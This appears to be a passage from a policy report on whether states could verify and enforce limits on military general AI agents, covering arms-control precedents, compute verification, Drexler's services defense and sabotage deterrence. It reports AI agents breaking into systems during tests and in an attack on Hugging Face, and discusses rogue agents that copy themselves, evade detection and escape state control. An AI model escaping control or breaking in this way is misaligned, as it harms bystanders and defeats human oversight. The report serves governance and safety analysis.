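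Competition makes a stronger promise difficult. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States then fears that a pause would cost it the lead, while China fears being left permanently behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China may well see any American proposal to slow down as part of the same effort.

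### What the two states have accepted so far

Washington and Beijing have so far accepted a promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither leader wants to delegate, and a channel for handling accidents. Neither commitment requires either military to cancel a programme, admit an inspector or reveal what its software can do. A written rule based on Bessent's broadest wording would be a real departure, because both armed forces already use weapons that fire without a human decision about each target.

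The common ground on runaway agents is still useful. The two governments have named the kind of accident that worries AI safety researchers, and a runaway agent could harm the country that built it as well as its rival. But an incident channel helps only after someone has built a general agent and lost control of it, and nothing Trump and Xi have agreed would stop either army from building one.

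## When major powers accept limits, and whether limits on general agents would qualify

The major powers gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers and the pledge about nuclear launches, because their armed forces did not want the capabilities these ruled out. But the United States and the Soviet Union also restricted missiles that both valued, and most armies have refrained from using poison gas since the First World War even though it works. Whether a limit on general agents is realistic depends partly on why these earlier limits held.

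### Five factors in past agreements

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the landmine treaty. They explain each attempt's success or failure by how much states wanted the limit and how workable it was. States weigh a weapon's horror against its military value, which matters most. A limit works better if its wording is clear, soldiers can obey it, rivals can check each other's compliance and few states need to agree. Armies defend weapons they already rely on, but before a weapon exists nobody knows how useful it will be. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth draw on, found that states resist bans on weapons that are the only means of achieving some goal.

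The table gives rough ratings for five cases.

| Case | Military value | Can a rival see a violation? | Substitutes | Capable states | Timing | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes, after use | Guns | Few | Before deployment | Joined the ban |
| Antipersonnel mines | Moderate | Yes, after use | Artillery, other mines | Many | After generations of use | Stayed out |
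| AI control of nuclear launch | Low | No | People | Nine | Before adoption | US and China pledged human control |
| Autonomous weapons | High for some tasks | Rarely | Piloted and fiber-optic drones | Many | During early use | US and Russia resist binding rules |
| General agents | Unknown, perhaps very high | Rarely | AI services, if Drexler is right | Few for now | Before heavy military use | No negotiations |

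Military value fits the last column best, and ease of detection explains less on its own. Mines leave evidence, yet the major powers stayed out of the ban. Washington and Beijing made the nuclear pledge even though neither can verify the other's compliance. The ratings of military value may be partly circular, because people readily call a weapon useless once its owners have given it up.

Major powers have held back from using gas even though it has military value. Even the threat of it slows an enemy down, because soldiers have to fight in masks and protective suits. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint to the suffering gas causes and to the fear that the enemy will reply in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate the same way. Retaliation is a credible threat because soldiers know when an enemy has used gas on them.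 It may be less credible for general agents, because a rival might never learn that a headquarters had handed its planning to one.

Clear wording also helped. "No gas" is easy to understand, but rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets and not others broke down in wartime. A ban on general agents would probably resemble the submarine rules, because it would depend on how broad a system's work is and how often a person approves it. The US–Soviet missile treaties also had complicated rules, but only two states had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. These treaties are probably the most hopeful comparison for agents, because an agreement between the United States and China would, for now, cover most of the developers able to build the strongest ones.

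### What inspectors would learn

Arms races waste money on both sides, yet states rarely agree to stop them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that could help the other side in a war. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. A workable deal must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned. In their formal model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

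Past cases show that states' willingness to accept limits depends heavily on what is being limited. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused. One reason was that inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. In the 1990s Iraq had given up its banned weapons but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, because the inspection teams, which the CIA had in fact penetrated, could help the United States overthrow him.

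The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

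Limits on general agents would be much harder to verify. To find out whether a headquarters was using a service or an agent, an inspector would need to know what officers had asked the system to do, what it did next and who approved each step. For a military planning system, those records are the war plans. A sensor like the one at the missile factory may have no physical difference to measure, because a service and an agent can run the same model on the same chips.

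Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies and reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, since the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. But these plants are specialized and isolated, so inspectors can enter them without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Almost no agreements have emerged there. They place cyber weapons and modern drones in this zone and expect AI to join them.

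Their forecast of "insurmountable challenges" for AI controls may be too strong. They deliberately set aside political factors, and governments frightened enough of runaway agents might tolerate more exposure than they did over anti-satellite weapons. But their analysis explains why goodwill between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

### An illustrative model of the choice

Suppose two rival states consider a ban on general agents. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Each state measures its gains against an unrestrained race, which counts as 0. If both keep the ban, each gains *R*. If one state cheats, its rival detects the cheating with probability *p*, in which case the ban collapses and the cheater gains 0. If the cheating goes undetected, the cheater gains *T*.

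Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*) × *T* on average, while complying is worth *R*. Complying is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*T*

With *R* = 4 and *T* = 10, the chance of detection, *p*, must reach 0.6 for restraint to hold. If a state can hide its agents in ordinary data centers and *p* is only 0.2, restraint holds only when *T* is at most 5. Punishment can partly replace detection. Adding a penalty of 5 for a caught cheater lowers the required chance from 0.6 to 0.4. But someone has to impose the penalty, and the five European states that left the landmine treaty faced no serious one.

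A state also has to worry that it will be the only one to comply. Suppose undetected cheating by its rival would leave it worse off by *S* = 12, and it estimates the probability of this as *q*. Joining is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 12*q*, so the state joins only if *q* is 25% or less. A government that sincerely intends to keep the ban could therefore still refuse to sign it because it distrusts its rival.

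Inspections can also expose secrets. If those secrets are worth 2 to the state, it joins only when *q* is 12.5% or less. If they are worth more than 4, it stays out however honest it thinks its rival is. Stricter inspection lowers the chance of undetected cheating but increases the loss from exposed secrets, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

An agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development during which computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a state that secretly resumes development needs to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Matched safety research that both sides verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These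 figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism would plausibly apply to agents too, because more computing power also lets a cheater run more copies of an agent.

### Detecting training and detecting use

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on detecting training, the long computation that creates a model. General agents run on models that are already trained, and running a model (inference) uses the same kind of chips for an agent as for a chatbot.

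Training can be conspicuous, and methods for detecting it are improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that nobody had systematically tested automatic classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) reported that a power meter outside the chips could recognize synchronous training, in which many chips work in step, even when an operator had hidden it among declared inference. For long training runs, the test caught most disguised cases within a day. The only disguise that weakened the test was varying the amount of real work in each step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) took similar measurements on an Nvidia H200, a common data-center chip.

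A meter that distinguishes training from inference would do little to limit general agents, because running an agent is inference. A limit on training could still slow the development of more capable agents. But armies could keep building agents from their existing models, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that letting a model reason for longer can add new capabilities without any new training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a threshold for training computation as a proxy for dangerous systems, because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for negotiators to specify those systems directly.

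Some proposals come closer to detecting use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips. The fingerprints could show that the records an operator hands over are genuine, but an inspector would still have to read those records to learn whether people had approved an agent's steps. The paper leaves it to others to determine whether a workload complies. In a summary of its research, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that checking compliance with AI rules may require the detailed content of computations, including data and code. A military would guard that content most closely.

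The same group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic about data centers in general. Its *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify rules on both the development and the deployment of AI in data centers within a few years, if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built hardware. Deployment includes running agents, so this finding is the most relevant to restricting them. But a state would have to allow that hardware in the buildings where its forces do their planning, and every covered building would have to be known. Inspectors might also miss agents running on smaller machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, does not cover consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors.

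Human sources may do better than instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblower programs among the few methods that could still work if a state spread its AI development over many small clusters. They also suit limits on agents because the officers in a headquarters know whether anyone approves the system's steps. But an officer who reported this to a foreign inspector would risk a long prison sentence, and a small secret unit has few potential informants.

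Inspectors who obtained the system itself might still be unsure what it could do. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, cites software that authorizes each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. Such software helps an owner who wants to keep control, but a state hiding an agent has no reason to install it where an inspector could see the results.

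A detection rate of 0.6 therefore seems plausible for large training runs in known data centers. For the military use of agents, the rate is probably much closer to 0.2, and even that may be too high. Both figures are guesses, but the gap is wide enough to justify treating a treaty on training and a treaty on military use as separate proposals.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

Limits on general agents would need less verification if states did not want the agents very much. Commanders value control and must answer for what their forces do. An American captain put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis because of that concern. An agent that may act against its owner is a poor weapon. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that restraint was easier with chemical and biological weapons because they are unreliable and hard to control.

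In the model, this fear reduces *T*. Suppose a secret agent would be worth 10 to an army, but has a 5% chance of turning on it and causing a loss of 100. The expected gain from undetected cheating falls to 5, and restraint holds even when inspectors catch only one cheater in five. At a 6% chance the gain falls to 4, which equals the gain from joint restraint, so no inspection is needed. The gain from restraint also rises, because a ban protects each state from its rival's accidents as well as its own. Leaders who disagree about the risk by a few percentage points could therefore reach opposite decisions.

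The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests may have changed some estimates. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington policy institute. A general who reads about the break-ins might well conclude that nobody should connect such agents to military networks.

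The same general might also notice that the agents' break-ins succeeded. To a cyber command, that is evidence of what agents can do, so the incidents could raise estimates of both an agent's value and its risk. The Pentagon's behavior fits this reading better. After the summer's disclosures, its top AI officer rejected "unilateral disarmament", and in October Army Cyber Command was still giving its agents more tasks to do alone.

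Self-interest also becomes a weaker reason to accept limits if safety research succeeds. An agent that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon and less dangerous to that owner. It can still attack a rival, so the danger to others does not fall. Self-interest may therefore delay military agents while they are unreliable, but it is a weak basis for a permanent limit. Self-interest may be strongest in nuclear command, where a single mistake could be fatal.

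### Limits that might pass

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the most ambitious proposal, a treaty that would halt development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. A related paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how governments could check that researchers were not doing forbidden work. In the model, a halt has the largest *R* for anyone who fears losing control of AI and the largest *T* for a state that thinks it could win the race. A halt would become realistic only if the leading governments shared the fear of losing control.

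A warning agreement would require much less. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China could still carry out large training runs, but would declare every run above a certain size and let monitors check it. Neither side gives up a capability, so there is less to gain from cheating, and each side is less likely to be surprised. The deal makes sense only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, since a state that expects to win outright would benefit from hiding its progress. Daley also describes how fear of spying could wreck even this agreement. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

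Rules on conduct avoid some of these problems. Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating what AI systems visibly do, such as how unmanned ships behave near other vessels. Vaynman and Volpe likewise recommend managing behavior where capabilities are too hard to inspect. For general agents, two states could promise not to send agents into each other's nuclear command networks and not to release agents that copy themselves onto foreign computers. The victim can sometimes detect a violation without inspecting the other state's systems, but it may be unable to prove who sent the agent, and the damage may already be done. Still, both governments have strong reasons to avoid these acts, so they could accept such promises soon.

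Governments could also prepare verification methods before they agree on limits. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a verification system that rival states could add quickly to existing data centers. Joint tests at civilian data centers would expose few military secrets and give negotiators measured detection rates instead of guesses.

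The most likely result may be a treaty like the nuclear test ban of 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Unable to agree, the two sides banned only the tests they could detect without inspectors, which were those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A similar AI treaty would limit large training runs but not the use of agents. The 1963 treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout from testing, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. Armies under a training limit would have the same reason to put their effort into whatever the treaty left out.

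## Defending a services world against rogue actors and against a great power

If some countries ban general agents and at least one major power keeps them, the countries with the ban would depend on AI services for protection, both from that power and from anyone who built an agent illegally. Drexler sketches such a defense in Sections 29.5, 31 and 32 of his report. He had in mind an agent that appears in a world already well supplied with powerful services, and his plan is more convincing against that threat than against an army.

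### Drexler's four measures

Drexler starts by distinguishing very capable AI from unmatched AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have in fields such as hacking and strategic planning. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if it substantially outperforms the rest of civilization combined in that field. An agent that plans better than any human general therefore has no superpower in planning if governments have services that plan just as well.

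Drexler proposes four measures to keep agents in that position. The first is a series of simulated contests in which some AI services invent attacks and others design defenses. The simulations can give the attackers better technology and the defenders far more equipment. Drexler wants the contests to cover, at least on paper, nearly everything an attacker could invent.

Second, governments install the winning defenses before anyone needs them, with more computing power and equipment than seems necessary. Third, they monitor physical resources. Monitors estimate the most harm an untrusted actor could do with what it has, erring on the high side but not so far that everyone looks dangerous. Fourth, security services physically block the threats the monitors find. Drexler expects crude measures to require harsh interventions or tight limits on what people may own, and better-designed ones to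 be milder.

In a hypothetical case, a general agent working for a terrorist group tries to make a dangerous virus. Because the simulated contests included this plan, suppliers already screen orders for genetic material. Monitors notice that the group has bought more laboratory equipment than its cover business needs, and the police seize it. Nobody has to work out the agent's goals or send another general agent after it. Drexler stresses that his plan does not depend on anyone learning how to give a general agent the right goals.

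### Time, resources and consent

The plan depends on services becoming highly capable before dangerous agents do. That looks less likely than it did in 2019, because developers now build services and agents from the same models, and the two are improving together.

It also depends on a very large advantage in resources. Drexler says defenders could have "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" for intelligence, planning and equipment, since a whole civilization could contribute. One of his section headings adds the condition that the preparation is "unopposed". Preparation would be unopposed if the dangerous agents did not yet exist, but a holdout state would exist from the start. It could study the defenses as its rivals installed them, look for gaps and hide its own equipment.

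The holdout might also see the defense as a threat, because a system that watches the whole world and can physically stop any danger would be useful for conquest too. Drexler knows that nominally defensive weapons alarm neighbouring states, and he asks for security services that are impartial and truly defensive. But he sets aside the question of how governments with different aims and fears would come to trust them. At the end of Section 32 he argues against putting one benevolent AI agent in charge of the world, partly because the attempt would provoke "effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors". A worldwide security system run by a rival might provoke the same opposition.

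Drexler does not claim to have solved this problem. He writes that his analysis "necessarily raises more questions than it can explore", including whether the interests of powerful actors could align well enough to bring about a services world. A state's refusal to accept limits on agents is a discouraging sign that they may not.

### How large an attacker the defense can stop

A simple example shows how much the attacker's size matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a defense works only if the defenders have at least *k* times the attacker's resources, and everyone except the attacker contributes. If the attacker has a share *s* of the total, the defenders have 1 − *s*, so the defense holds when

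1 − *s* ≥ *k* × *s*, or *s* ≤ 1/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 10, the limit is about 9%. Defenders have 999 times the resources of a rogue actor with 0.1% of the world's total, far more than they need, but only 2.3 times those of a state with 30%, so the defense fails against the state.

| Advantage the defenders need (*k*) | Largest share they can stop | Rogue actor with 0.1% | State with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
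| 2 | 33% | Stopped | Stopped |
| 10 | 9% | Stopped | Not stopped |
| 100 | 1% | Stopped | Not stopped |
| 1,000 | Just under 0.1% | Barely escapes | Not stopped |

The value of *k* depends on the kind of attack. It could be low for some software, and Drexler points out that a few operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security. But these proofs do not protect against faulty hardware or an employee who gives away a password. For biological weapons *k* could be very high, because an attacker needs only one working pathogen, while defenders have to protect everyone.

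The value of *k* also depends on how much better agents are than services. If an agent achieves ten times as much as a service with the same computing power, *k* rises tenfold. If *k* starts at 10, agents would have to be about 100 times as effective as services before the rogue actor could escape. The defense against small attackers could therefore hold even if Gwern is largely right about the advantages of agents. In the best-measured rogue case so far, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents presumably used far less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power.

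A rogue agent might grow by breaking into more computers. If its resources doubled every week while the defenders' stayed the same, it would go from 0.1% to the 9% limit in six to seven weeks. Drexler's surveillance would have to detect it before then.

The 2.3-to-1 ratio probably overstates the defenders' advantage over the state. Neither side would spend all its resources on the contest, but the ratio would still hold if both spent the same proportion. However, the defenders are many governments with separate budgets and secrets. If they could combine only half of their resources effectively, they would have 35% of the total against the state's 30%.

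The example also shows a gap in Drexler's argument about superpowers. A state with 30% does not outperform everyone else combined, so it has no superpower in Bostrom's sense, but it is still too strong for a defense that needs a tenfold advantage. This would be true even if the state used only services, and it is arguably true of great powers today. They hold back mostly because they fear retaliation. For a great power, then, the important question about general agents is whether these agents would weaken that fear.

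### Closed borders, retaliation and an address

Physical surveillance works best where the authorities can enter a building. If a rogue actor rents computers in a country that has accepted the restriction, the police can inspect the machines. A great power can keep foreign inspectors out, so the defenders have to rely on satellites, spies and trade records.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centers gives an incomplete picture of what a state can do, because better algorithms let it do more with the same hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. A cautious monitor could allow for this by assuming that every chip might do ten times as much as expected, but many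 ordinary data centers would then look like threats. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington concludes that it is racing towards superintelligence.

Physical security measures are a bigger problem. Police can seize a criminal's computers, but destroying a government's data center is an attack on a state that can retaliate. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that the United States, under its 2018 nuclear policy, might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

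Some people who want an international halt to the most advanced AI accept force as a last resort. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, which could include narrowly targeted airstrikes after diplomacy has failed. A small country might believe that threat, but the United States, Russia and China would have good reason to doubt it because each could reply with nuclear weapons.

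A state is in one respect easier to deal with than a rogue agent, because others know where to find it. Its leaders have cities, trade and their own positions to lose, and other governments can offer them something in exchange for restraint. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might make no sense against an uncontrolled agent. Once the agent can copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions and lawsuits have little effect on it, and even force may not work. A criminal group falls between the two, because the threat of prison can deter its members but not its software.

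*Infinite Potential*, from the American research organization RAND, describes an exercise that tested the rogue case. Participants played senior officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives were responsible. Finding out who was behind the attack was key, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. The right response could be a threat if a government had ordered the attack, or help with the clean-up if it had lost control of its own agents.

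If defenders find a rogue agent too late, their options become drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialized AI tool to hunt the agent. None of these is sure to work, and all could do great harm to bystanders. The case for Drexler's plan against rogue actors therefore rests mostly on catching them early.

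### Agents that leave the holdout's control

A holdout state can also create rogue agents by accident. If one state runs general agents and has a 2% chance each year of losing control of one, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is about 18%. The 2% is a guess, but the total risk rises with more years and more holdouts.

An escaped military agent would probably be harder to catch than a hobbyist's, because the army may have trained it to withstand an enemy. It may also know what the defenders are looking for. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that developers already train AI on the methods for detecting malicious behavior. Developers would have to keep the results of Drexler's simulated contests out of that training data, which is difficult if thousands of engineers need those results to build the defenses.

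Criminal groups and other states could also steal an agent. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American agent if it wanted to. A criminal group that stole an agent would get the software but not the state's data centers, so it would start with only a small share of the world's resources. The resource example suggests that the defenders could still stop it. A second great power that stole the agent would have the computers to use it, and the defenders would then face two holdouts.

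The holdout also has reason to keep its agents from escaping or being stolen, since they could then attack it too. It might cooperate with its rivals on this even while it refuses every limit on its own forces. But it would already have built the agents by then, and defenders would depend on it to admit quickly that it had lost one.

### Services at machine speed

The resource example assumes that the holdout wants to attack and that its agents make an attack easier. Drexler doubts that agents would add much, because he expects AI security services to match the agents' tactical speed while people continue to make the strategic choices.

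This is plausible where people can decide in advance what the services may do, as a ship's crew does when it switches on an automatic gun, but less plausible against an attack that nobody foresaw.

Suppose an agent inside a network makes one move a minute for a day, or 1,440 moves. Advance permissions cover 95% of the responses, and an officer needs ten minutes to decide each of the other 72. That is 12 hours of work, which two officers can share. If the agent makes one move a second, officers have 4,320 responses to decide, which takes 720 hours of work and requires 90 officers on eight-hour shifts. A large country can find 90 officers, but each decision still takes ten minutes, during which the agent makes 600 more moves.

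The defenders can shorten the delay by widening the advance permissions. Each extension gives the services more freedom to choose their own steps, until the defense as a whole works like a general agent. The defenders could also make the delay less harmful, for example by dividing networks into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others. Drexler's simulated contests should help, because officers won't have to think during a war about attacks the services have already discovered.

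Services can probably match agents in air defense and routine network defense, where there are few possible responses. An attacker who can choose the time, place and method has more to gain from an agent. Drexler's reply therefore reduces the holdout's advantage but doesn't remove it.

### Whether agents would undermine nuclear deterrence

The most serious advantage would be the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile shield without gaps.

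*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for what this would change. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can fly, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Suppose *I* = 1 and *D* = 100. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize must exceed 910, which is more than nine times the damage from retaliation. If AI raised the chance to 90%, a prize of about 12 would be enough, so the same arsenals would deter far less.

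The paper also argues that a state behind in the race to human-level AI has no second strike, so waiting does not protect it. This argument assumes that the winner dominates its rivals in every field. In an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. Wildeford and Delaney likewise think that nuclear powers could probably harden their systems enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation.

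A state with hidden submarines has simple ways to respond, such as building more decoys or keeping more submarines at sea. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could do harm, because it might make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. A holdout state could therefore make its rivals more dangerous to itself just by keeping its capabilities secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

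If a great power's agents might become that useful, its rivals could threaten to sabotage them first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A great power would expect a rival's superintelligence either to dominate it or to escape control and threaten everyone, so it would disable the rival's project before completion. Because both sides would know this, neither would try to build superintelligence.

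The attacks could start with covert sabotage and escalate to cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks's clearest example of a red line is a project in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. The proposal also calls for governments to build data centers far from cities, allow inspections and tell one another which projects they would attack. Countries that had banned general agents could do most of this with AI services and ordinary weapons.

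Critics doubt that the threat would work. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, among them a red line that others can monitor and a threat severe enough to outweigh the gains from crossing it. He thinks the proposal fails on both. AI takes over research gradually, so there is no single day on which a state crosses the line. Inspections might help, but a state would have to threaten an attack to obtain them, and it would need the inspections to know when an attack is justified.

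He also expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects kept going. If a project loses one month in every three to attacks, twelve months of work takes eighteen months.

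*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. It therefore gives up little by continuing, and it may escape sabotage. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something else it values, which would increase the danger of a wider war.

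Wildeford and Delaney add that a leader may be deterred from carrying out the threat, since he might rather take his chances with the rival's AI than risk nuclear war by bombing a data center. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that stability would require each side to see the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. If one side hides or hardens its data centers, the balance fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that strong protection against hackers and saboteurs would leave only the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable.

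Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are really about a race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had named the strategy. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM relies on striking a project before it succeeds. The largest data centers give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, and most forecasts put the automated research phase at months or years, long enough for a rival to act. Red lines can deter without being exact. The United States has not said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. Even a threat that fails to stop a project forces the other side to spend money on protection and reveals how determined that side is.

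This is a good answer to the demand for perfect deterrence but a weaker one on delay, because a six-month setback helps only if the defenders use the time well. They could use it to install more of Drexler's defenses, which makes sabotage and services more useful together than either is alone.

The main limitation of sabotage as a way to enforce a restriction on agents, however, is that most military uses of agents are poor targets. A huge data center running a fleet of automated AI researchers is conspicuous and alarming. Few governments would risk a war to stop an army from running existing agents in its headquarters to plan supplies and break into networks, which is less visible and less alarming. Deterrence might prevent a holdout from gaining an overwhelming lead while leaving it free to use general agents in most of the ways that commanders want.

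Frelinger and Mueller, two researchers at RAND, propose a different route to stability in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by striking first. Their advice on data centers is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's, since he wants states to leave them exposed. Like Frelinger and Mueller, Mazarr favors resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he prefers it and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

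Resilience fits Drexler's plan better. A country with sound software, protected power stations and spare communications is harder for any attacker to hurt, including a rogue agent that threats can't deter. Resilience also gives a rival less reason to fear a sudden attack than bombers aimed at the rival's data centers would. But it doesn't stop the rival from building more agents, so the country has to keep its protection ahead of them.

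### Agents on the defending side

If services fall short and sabotage is too risky, the defenders might build general agents themselves. Drexler's services would make this easy, since they could also develop agents. A government could therefore keep the restriction in peacetime while retaining the ability to build agents if needed.

The reserve might deter a holdout, but it would be hard to use safely. If the holdout's agents were already inside the defenders' networks, the defenders would not have months for testing and would be tempted to release an agent that engineers had assembled in a week. Building and testing the agent beforehand would avoid the rush, but the government would then own a general agent, and the only restriction would be the government's promise not to switch it on.

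The defenders might need only a narrower system, such as the hunting tool that Vermeer considered. Its goal would cover one domain, finding and removing a particular rogue agent, but it might have to work for weeks and choose its own route through many networks. A treaty could allow such tools if they worked only on computers whose owners had agreed. That permission would not cover a great power's networks, so the tool would help against escaped agents but not against the state that built them.

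Even if full parity kept the peace, each state that armed itself against the holdout would raise the risk of a rogue agent for all of them. If each state running general agents has the same 2% chance per year of losing control of one, the chance of an escape within ten years rises from 18% with one such state to about 64% with five.

The defenders could entrust agents to only one or two powers, which would use them on behalf of the rest. This restriction would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. India has refused to join that treaty, and a state not allowed agents would have a similar reason to refuse the restriction.
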